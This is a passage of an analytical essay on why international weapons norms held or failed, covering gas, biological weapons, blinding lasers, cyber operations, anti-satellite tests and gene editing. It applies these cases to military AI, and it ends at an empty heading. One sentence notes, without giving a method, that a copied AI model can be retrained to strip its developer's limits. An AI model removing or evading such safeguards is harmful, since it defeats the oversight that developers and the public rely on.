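The norm against gas is older than any effective gas weapon. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most major powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States refused. Its delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no reason to spare men from gas when navies could lawfully drown hundreds of sailors at night by torpedoing their ship. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the declaration mattered because it set gas apart from other weapons before armies depended on it.

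The 1899 Hague ban on gas projectiles did not prevent gas warfare. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that the ban did not apply because a cylinder was not a projectile. The Allies soon used gas as well, and by the usual estimate it killed about 90,000 people during the war. Price finds it significant that Germany looked for a loophole rather than rejecting the rule.

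The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited all use of poisonous gases in war. It did not ban producing or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. According to Price, supporters of chemical weapons had unintentionally strengthened the stigma against them. American industrialists and officers who wanted money and protection for chemical production told the public how terrible a future gas war would be, and many people concluded that nobody should fight one.

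Over the next twenty years, states used gas mostly against enemies that could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, but neither used it against Britain or the United States. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers but did not use gas on the battlefield, even though its chemists had discovered nerve agents, which the Allies did not have. When Hitler raised the subject in 1943, an industrialist reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Germany therefore held back partly because it wrongly feared that the Allies could retaliate with nerve agents.

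British leaders also thought mostly about consequences. In 1940 they prepared to use gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, though one general objected that Britons might then wonder whether it mattered which side won. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic". They advised against the attacks on military grounds.

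The Pacific war offers better evidence for a norm. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, and its soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels where gas would have been effective. In May, General George Marshall, the US army chief of staff, suggested that gas was no less humane than flamethrowers. The United States still kept Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first, but it dropped two atomic bombs in August. Gas had been stigmatized for decades, while the atomic bomb was too new to carry a stigma. The comparison supports Price and Tannenwald, but American leaders also expected the atomic bomb to have a far greater effect on Japan's government, which could also explain their choice.

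### Why submarines and bombers were different

States had also agreed to limit submarine warfare and said they would not bomb civilians, but those limits collapsed in the Second World War. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, accepted it. On the first day of the war with Britain, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, against orders. Germany lifted its restrictions over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rules on bombing were weaker because a 1923 draft code had never become law. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany promised not to bomb civilians, but by 1942 Britain was deliberately attacking residential districts.

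Jeffrey Legro compared the three cases in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) and *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He judged each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments endorsed it. The submarine rule was at least as strong as the rule on gas by those measures, yet it failed quickly. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the difference, since both sides had submarines, bombers and gas.

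Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarine attacks on trade as its way to win, so it pressed to remove the limits on them. The Royal Navy focused on battleships and was slower to use its submarines this way. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force gave more attention to supporting the army. Most army officers disliked gas because it depended on the wind, slowed their own advance and did not suit the mobile warfare they had trained for. They therefore neither prepared for it nor lobbied to use it.

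Military culture explains the contrast among the three weapons better than the strength of the norms does, and it also explains why Britain and Germany behaved differently under the same submarine rule. But the stigma on gas may have helped to form officers' dislike of it, in which case the norm explains some of the restraint that Legro attributes to culture. The evidence from the Second World War is not enough to separate the two influences. If Legro is right, a rule on military AI will be most likely to break down when it forbids something that a powerful military service considers central to how it fights.

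### Has the norm against chemical weapons weakened?

Since 1945, states have broken the norm against using chemical weapons several times but have never used nuclear weapons, even though the law on chemical weapons is now much stricter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It has 193 parties and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). No comparable treaty binds the nuclear powers. One reason for the difference is that chlorine is cheap and has ordinary industrial uses, and a state can easily deny using it as a weapon, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

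Governments accused of using gas have answered in similar ways for a century.

| Accused government | Its answer | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915 | Cylinders are not projectiles | Its enemies used gas too |
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopian atrocities justified reprisals | The League of Nations imposed sanctions for the invasion, not the gas |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | At first denial, later that Iran had used gas first | The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it |
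| Syria, 2013–18 | Denial | A disarmament deal, later air strikes and loss of voting rights at the OPCW |
| Russia, since 2022 | Denial | Western sanctions |

*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2020) helps interpret these answers by separating disputes over a norm's application (whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there) from disputes over its validity (whether anyone should accept it at all). The paper argues that disputes over application are normal and can strengthen a norm by clarifying it, unless they become so constant that nobody knows what the norm forbids, and that disputes over validity do more damage. In other work, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that a robust norm must also guide behaviour, so analysts should look at compliance and at how other states react to a breach, as well as at what governments say.

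Mahan disputed the validity of the norm against gas in 1899. In their excuses, Germany and Italy argued about how the norm applied, as did the United States when it claimed in Vietnam that the rules on gas did not cover tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed that claim by banning tear gas as a method of warfare while allowing police to use it. A government that flatly denies using chemical weapons disputes only the facts. Judged by what governments say, the norm is therefore as strong as it has ever been.

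States have followed these norms less well in their actions than in their words. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran for years, and in March 1988 its forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. UN investigators had confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, but the United States went on sharing intelligence with Iraq because it did not want Iran to win. Iraq learned that it could use gas with few consequences. Shock at the attacks did help to produce the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years later.

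States reacted more strongly to Syria. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the United States' count. Syria then joined the convention under American and Russian pressure and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Yet its forces later dropped chlorine on towns, and investigators also blamed them for a sarin attack in 2017. Russia blocked further action in the Security Council. The United States carried out air strikes in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France.

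In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. OPCW experts later found tear gas in samples from the front but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use was widespread and increasing. Russia denies the accusations. These agents serve mainly to drive soldiers out of cover, and no government has reported Russia using nerve agents on the battlefield.

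The norm against chemical weapons may have survived because it serves powerful states. Ward Thomas, quoted in Duck of Minerva, argues that states are more likely to restrict weapons that would help the weak catch up with the strong. This fits recent decades, when rich states with modern air forces have had little use for gas. But it fits poorly with Germany's use of gas in 1915, when Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and was one of the strongest military powers. It also doesn't explain why Russia, a great power with good reason to keep gas out of the hands of weaker states, would risk weakening the norm for small gains in trench fighting.

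## How have norms fared against weapons and technologies that were still new?

The record is mixed. No state is known to have broken the ban on blinding lasers, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons with a vast secret program. Hackers working for several governments have attacked the kinds of infrastructure that UN norms protect. Nobody has publicly reported a satellite-destroying missile test since the United States renounced such tests in 2022, though that is a short time to judge by.

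A new technology may be easier to restrict because few officers or companies depend on it yet. But governments know less about what they are giving up, and they may want it back once they find out. Both points applied to the first international ban on air attack.

### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague conference of 1899, states agreed for five years not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The declaration was legally binding, but only in wars where every belligerent was a party to it. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) traces the time limit to an American delegate, Captain William Crozier. He thought balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit civilians and bring no military advantage, but he expected the technology to improve.

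The ban expired in September 1905 without being tested. Russia and Japan had fought a major war in 1904–05, but neither had an aircraft fit for bombing. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Russia were building airships. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, a contemporary newspaper report, records that thirty states backed a Belgian proposal to renew the ban, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany made its support conditional on unanimity. Of the 44 states, 27 adopted the new declaration. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out, while Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, joined.

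Italy bombed Ottoman forces in Libya from the air in 1911–12. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* explained at the time that the 1907 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from the air bound neither country, because only Turkey had signed it. Both had accepted a broader rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which France had proposed in 1907 as an alternative to a ban on aircraft. That rule did not prevent the air raids on cities in the First World War.

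The best explanation other than the ban for states' restraint up to 1905 is that balloons were useless as bombers, and this explains nearly all of it. The time limit probably made the ban acceptable, but it also gave the leading air powers an easy way out just as aircraft became valuable. A declaration's review date can have the same effect. The 1907 version is still formally in force because it was to last until a third peace conference, which never met. Ukraine has recently sent balloons carrying explosives and drones into Russia, but neither country is a party to the declaration.

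### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet Union resisted until 1971. It then negotiated the final text with the United States, and the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans developing, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons.

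Uselessness is a poor explanation for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale, as *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out. The article finds it more plausible that American planners feared poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to persuade them it was not worth having. He also faced heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. Whatever his motive, a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without another means of mass killing.

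The Soviet leadership drew a different conclusion and approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. Leitenberg counts forty to fifty research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Soviet scientists used new techniques in molecular genetics to try to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. By 1990 the programme had tested thirteen agents and could have begun producing thousands of tonnes within a year of an order.

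Western governments had suspected Soviet cheating since 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They learned how large the programme was only when the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. In the simple model of reciprocity with one-year rounds, a fourteen-year delay in detection raises the discount factor needed to deter cheating from 0.5 to 0.95. Deterrence also requires the cheater to expect retaliation, and the United States did not resume its own programme when it learned the scale of the Soviet one. Reciprocity therefore explains neither Soviet cheating nor American restraint well.

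American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia then agreed to inspections of military sites, but they never became routine, and talks on them ended in 1996. The denials suggest that Soviet leaders recognised the norm against biological weapons, but it did not restrain them.

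The Biological Weapons Convention now has 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but it still has no inspectorate. Since 2021 the United States has explicitly accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its compliance and verification, but procedural deadlock kept the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025.

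### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer these weapons, but not to develop or keep them. It also permits lasers for other military purposes, such as aiming, even if they sometimes blind someone. The United States had been developing tactical lasers for more than twenty years and opposed restrictions until shortly before the protocol was adopted. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale.

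Twenty years later, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies deploy them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that the ban had been remarkably successful. No party had violated it and no state had used a blinding laser in war. But she argued that it succeeded for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons.

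States that banned blinding lasers knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could do much the same job with lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which American forces used in Iraq. The protocol also did not ban lasers that kill. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than a person and operate where nobody would survive. Governments disagree about which existing weapons count as autonomous, and an outsider may be unable to tell how much a weapon does by itself. Crootof combined her list of features common to successful bans with a similar list by Sean Watts. Of the twelve resulting factors, she found that only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

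Human Rights Watch had conceded that lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but said this made a ban more urgent. That urgency is no reason to expect military powers to accept a ban. Crootof is right that the protocol is weak evidence of whether states would give up something they value. It does show that a consensus forum can ban a weapon before anyone has used it in battle. Crootof also thought states might regulate autonomous weapons that they would not prohibit.

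A critic writing for Just Security raised a different objection, that bans on particular technologies can become obsolete. Supporters of the protocol had called blindness uniquely terrible because it was incurable, but treatments are improving. So far this has not changed what states do. The best rival explanation for their restraint is that blinding lasers offered them little.

### Eleven norms for cyberspace

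In 2015 a group of government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by them. Most of the norms are about cooperation, such as helping other states after an attack or reporting flaws in software. A few set limits. A state should not attack the emergency teams that help other countries repair their networks, or damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, through cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law. It also should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace.

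That last condition leaves a large gap because states disagree about what international law requires in cyberspace. In an armed conflict, a power station can sometimes be a lawful target. The norms also do not prohibit espionage. In 2021, the United States accused Russian intelligence of breaking into government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. The intrusion was serious, but it did not clearly breach the infrastructure norm.

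Other operations are much harder to reconcile with the norms.

| Operation | Effect | Who blamed whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity for several hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the United States charged Russian officers in October 2020 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Malicious software spread worldwide and disrupted British hospitals | The United States and allies blamed North Korea in December 2017 |
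| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malicious software spread from Ukraine and cost companies billions of dollars | The United States, Britain and others blamed Russia in February 2018 |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Modems failed in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia invaded | The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022 |
| Albanian government services, July 2022 | Public services went offline | Albania and the United States blamed Iran in September 2022 |

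The first of these attacks came about five months after the experts finished their report. The accused governments denied responsibility in each case. None of them claimed a right to shut down hospitals or public services in peacetime, so in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, they disputed the facts but not the validity of the norms. But denial is easy in cyberspace, and the long delays in the table gave the attackers time to benefit.

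The accusations in the table all come from the targets and from Western governments, which publish such findings more often than others do. Western restraint has been uneven too. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially damaging code inside Russia's power grid. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water and transport systems to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this. If these accounts are correct, both governments were preparing to do what the infrastructure norm discourages. The norm covers damage but does not explicitly cover preparing for it, so a state can prepare an attack without violating the norm's wording.

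The norms gave governments a common standard to cite. When the EU condemned the attack on Viasat, it said Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Albania went further and broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. Sanctions and criminal charges have also become more common. But there is no clear sign that these responses led the accused governments to stop, and nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected.

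A more specific promise seemed to work better at first. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that network break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

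States have so far avoided cyber attacks that kill large numbers of people, and the best explanation other than norms is self-interest. A state that caused mass deaths would risk military retaliation. Secret access to a rival's network is also more useful for spying than for a single attack that reveals it. And damage can spread back to the attacker, as it did when NotPetya infected Russian companies.

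The UN has made more progress in building a forum than in settling what the norms require. A second group of experts failed to agree in 2017, mainly over how international law applies. The United States and Russia then backed separate UN negotiations, both of which reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. In July 2025 all members agreed on a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* calls it the first permanent forum on the subject since talks began in 1998.

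The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with one plenary session and one week of thematic meetings a year, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). An early procedural meeting ended without agreement on the agenda for the July plenary or on who would help run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The plenary still took place from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia used it to call for legally binding agreements, the Russian association NAMIB reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments have generally preferred to apply existing law and the voluntary norms. They suspect that a treaty on Russian terms would help governments control what their citizens read.

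The mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with weaker defences. It does not include investigating an attack or ruling on who was responsible. Campaigners may also find it hard to repeat the role they played against landmines, because a single government can object to an organisation's accreditation without explaining why, under rules published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. If up to three months of consultations fail to resolve the objection, the organisation needs a consensus of member states to be accredited. The thematic groups are due to meet in December 2026.

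### Tests that destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth to their target without first going into orbit. Hitting a satellite scatters debris that can destroy other satellites. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their return capsules.

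Harris asked other states to make the same pledge. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists the nine that had done so by early December: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France. The remaining EU members joined as a group in 2023, and by the end of that year 37 states, including the United States, had made the pledge.

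On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* lists Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Bolivia and the Central African Republic as voting against. India and Pakistan were among those abstaining. Foye and Hernández (2022) note in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that the resolution is not legally binding.

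Harris said the vote was helping to establish an international norm. About 80% of UN members voted for the resolution, which seems to support her, but only 19% have made the pledge themselves, well below the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a rough minimum for a cascade. The gap is probably weak evidence about most of the states concerned, because they have no such missiles and could not break the pledge if they made it. The positions of the United States, Russia, China and India matter more, because all four have destroyed satellites with missiles. Of these, only the United States voted in favour.

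Russia and China objected partly because the resolution restricts so little. States may still develop and keep anti-satellite missiles, test them by firing past a target, and use them in war. They may also test satellites that attack other satellites. Since 2008, Russia and China have promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space. It would not ban developing or testing ground-based missiles, and it contains no inspection system. Each side has therefore proposed limits that exempt much of what it wants to keep.

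No state is known to have carried out a destructive test since Russia's in November 2021. This is weak evidence for the norm because such tests were already rare, with only four in the fifteen years to the end of 2021, by China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia. If tests occurred at random at that rate, there would be a roughly 30% chance of seeing none in four and a half years, about the time since Harris's announcement. Eleven years also passed between the American and Indian tests, before any state had made this pledge.

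Governments' statements about those four events are more informative. China's test, at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, left thousands of pieces of debris that will stay in orbit for decades, and many governments protested. The United States and India then hit satellites at less than 300 kilometres, where debris falls back to Earth much sooner. The United States said it was protecting people on the ground from toxic fuel in a failing satellite. India said it had chosen a low altitude to avoid lasting debris. Russia hit a satellite at a higher altitude and denied that the fragments endangered anyone. Governments therefore thought they had to justify creating debris well before 2022. The pledge turned a vague expectation about debris into a clear rule that other states can apply.

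The rule is also unusually easy to check. Ground radar can track a missile launch and the resulting debris, so other states would learn of a breach within hours. There is no equivalent way to detect breaches involving chemical or biological weapons, or breaches in cyberspace.

The best rival explanation for American restraint is that the pledge serves American interests. The United States relies on satellites more than any other country does, and its 2008 interception had already shown that it could hit one. A government that had not yet shown this would give up more by making the pledge. Russia and China also have growing numbers of satellites to protect, so they may avoid further tests without accepting the norm. The norm would be harder to uphold with a state that thought it needed a destructive test, and no such case has clearly arisen since the pledge.

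The pledge also does not cover nuclear weapons in orbit, a potentially much worse danger. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could disable satellites across a wide range of orbits if it exploded. Russia denied the accusation, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

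### Genetic engineering

Scientists, not states, made the first rules on combining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety measures that were stricter the more dangerous an experiment might be. For riskier work, researchers were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

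Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, resisted any rules. But there is no well-known case of a scientist breaking the pause. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants, then relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

The pause was a success, but several things made it easy. It lasted only about seven months, and the scientists it held back had helped to design it. Most of them soon depended on a funder that could cut off their money. The scientists also limited the Asilomar meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human beings. Soviet scientists attended, but Leitenberg's history shows that their government was already applying molecular genetics to weapons at the time.

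Four decades later, scientists faced one of the questions that Asilomar had left out. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical to alter human embryos, and any children born from them could pass the changes on. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries also had laws against it.

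In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. Scientists around the world condemned him, including more than a hundred in China. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. The court found that he and two colleagues had practised medicine illegally and forged ethics documents, and it confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

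The reaction suggests the norm was strong, but it came too late to protect the three children. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, and none stopped him. His colleagues' condemnation also hurt him less than the court's punishment. He had apparently expected praise, so he either misread the norm or thought success would overturn it.

No other scientist has publicly reported the birth of an edited child. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them. These laws, or the poor safety of the technique, may explain the restraint since 2018 better than a norm does. If methods become safer, safety will explain less of any continued restraint. In 2025 American start-ups announced research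 on editing embryos, and three professional bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

### The six cases compared

| Case and date | Rule | Legal form | Who resisted | What followed | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | No bombs from balloons or similar new devices | Treaty, limited to five years | In 1907, most leading air powers | Lapse in 1905, a weak renewal, then widespread bombing | Balloons were too inaccurate to be useful |
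| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | No development, production or stockpiling | American renunciation, then a treaty without inspections | The Soviet Union until 1971, then secretly | American disarmament and a vast Soviet programme | The United States had nuclear weapons instead |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No use or transfer | Treaty protocol | The United States until 1995 | No known use in war | States had good substitutes |
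| Cyberspace, 2015 | Eleven norms, including one protecting critical infrastructure | Voluntary norms | Few openly; disputes over international law | Repeated attacks, followed by denials | Fear of retaliation and the value of spying limit the worst attacks |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles | National pledges and a non-binding resolution | Russia and China; India abstained | No known test since | Tests were rare, and debris harms the tester too |
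| Genetic engineering, 1975 and 2015 | A pause and safety rules; later, no pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientists' rules, then funding conditions and national laws | Some scientists | Compliance in the 1970s; a breach in 2018 and prison | Short pause; national laws; an unsafe technique |

Six cases are too few to establish how often such norms hold or why. Even if three of the six counted as successes and the cases were a random sample, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The sample is also not random, since proposals that failed early often go unrecorded. Crootof's twelve factors, if each is simply present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways, so many different theories will fit six outcomes equally well.

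The count also depends on how one divides the cases and judges success. The Biological Weapons Convention looks successful if judged by whether states openly defend the weapons, but disastrous if judged by whether the Soviet Union gave them up. Asilomar and the ban on edited babies could count as two cases instead of one. The verdict on anti-satellite tests rests on less than five years of evidence, which may be too little. In 1974, about five years after Nixon renounced biological weapons, almost nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about its new biological weapons programme.

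## Which features of a technology make norms hold, and does AI have them?

Norms hold best against weapons that armies can do without, especially if the rule is simple, breaches are easy to see and only a few states need to comply. AI as a whole meets almost none of these conditions. Some uses of AI meet several, but the rules states would most readily accept are mostly the hardest to check.

### Six conditions

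In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) separate the conditions that make states want a rule from those that make it workable. They built on earlier lists by Crootof and the law professor Sean Watts. Six conditions recur in this literature.

*Perceived horror* is how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising people think a weapon is. It depends on history as well as on the injuries the weapon causes. Scharre and Lamberth see no obvious reason why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, and they think ancient prohibitions on poison helped turn states against gas. Watts adds that states rarely restrict weapons whose wounds army doctors already know how to treat.

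*Military value* is what a state would lose by giving up a weapon, after allowing for substitutes. Scharre and Lamberth think it matters most to whether states want a rule. Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* (2015) gives the example of flechettes, small metal darts that a shell releases in large numbers. Proposals for a ban failed in the early 1970s, reportedly because armies seldom used the darts. The United States, the only country that admitted having them, wanted to keep them at the time, but it phased them out by the 1980s without a ban, probably because cluster munitions worked better.

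*Clarity* is how easily both sides can tell whether an act violates a norm. Scharre and Lamberth add that a rule on an immature technology should describe a weapon's purpose, because technical details will change. The laser protocol, for example, covers lasers designed to blind.

*Visibility* is the chance that other states will learn of a breach, whether from inspectors, satellites or spies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections, perhaps because governments assumed they could see a rival building battleships.

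The *number of capable actors* is how many states and armed groups could use the technology, and so would have to comply. *Support from leading powers* means that the states with the most to give up accept the rule. A treaty can attract many members without their support. The cluster munitions convention had 93 parties by 2015 without the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel.

These lists agree partly because they draw on one another. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), for instance, also says that arms control works better with clear lines, but it cites Crootof, Watts and Scharre for this. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from four independent studies.

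### Where the experts disagree

Legro's *Which norms matter?* (1997) attributes the collapse of the submarine rule to naval culture, because the rule had scored well on his three measures of a norm's strength: specificity, durability and concordance (how widely states affirm it). Scharre and Lamberth blame the rule itself, because a submarine that stopped to look after a merchant crew lost the concealment it depended on. They conclude that complete bans last longer than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances.

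If Scharre and Lamberth are right, a complete ban on autonomous weapons would hold better than a rule about supervising them, but if Legro is right, neither would hold once an air force or navy had built its plans around such weapons. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the form of the rule cannot explain why the British and German navies treated the same rule so differently.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 law journal comment, also questions the preference for bans. It draws on the 1996 landmine rules to argue that regulation would do more than a ban to make autonomous weapons comply with international law. Scharre and Lamberth concede part of this. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions read like simple bans, but their drafters wrote complicated exceptions into the definitions. The US–Soviet missile treaties were openly complicated, but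 they had only two parties and applied in peacetime, when states were under less pressure to cheat.

Writers also disagree about whether it helps to act early. States banned gas shells in 1899 before armies had fielded them widely, but the United States stayed out because it did not know how useful they would be. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, expected the same uncertainty to prevent a specific rule on autonomous weapons in the near future. The war in Ukraine has since reduced that uncertainty, but mostly by showing armies how useful drones with some autonomy can be.

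Sweijs and Romansky think a norm must be enforceable, as well as adoptable and verifiable, to change behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that fear of reprisal is what restrains armies in wartime.

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, is more hopeful about norms for valuable weapons. He argues from nuclear history that norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions support them. He also thinks that "epistemic communities", networks of experts whose technical judgement governments trust, can get arms control started. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But American security guarantees and the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium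 also kept the number down. The closest equivalent to these materials for AI is advanced chips, so the nuclear comparison suits the largest AI models, which need many of them, much better than the software in a small drone.

### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Anyone who has an AI model can copy it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains a copy can also retrain it to remove limits its developer built in. A norm that depends on keeping the technology in a few hands can therefore fail after a single theft or public release.

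Military AI has already spread well beyond the great powers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists examples from nine countries, including Estonia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine, and classifies systems from seven of them as deployed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how fighting methods also spread to groups that will never sign a declaration. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. So far the cartels have acquired human skill with drones rather than AI, but they could acquire AI in the same way.

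AI also comes largely from civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications "unusually small". A government can give a commercial reason for nearly every early step towards a military system, such as buying chips or training a model to recognise vehicles. Other states may suspect a military purpose but have nothing to object to.

The same hardware may operate with or without autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the software carries out alone. An inspector examining the drone would learn that it could attack on its own, but not how a unit would use it in battle.

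AI also causes no distinctive injury of the kind that helped campaigns against gas, mines and blinding lasers. A missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target, so Watts's medical test gives no grounds for a ban. The main objections to autonomous weapons are that a machine should not decide whom to kill and that nobody could be held responsible. Many people find these objections convincing, but campaigners cannot illustrate them with photographs of victims.

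### What outsiders can check

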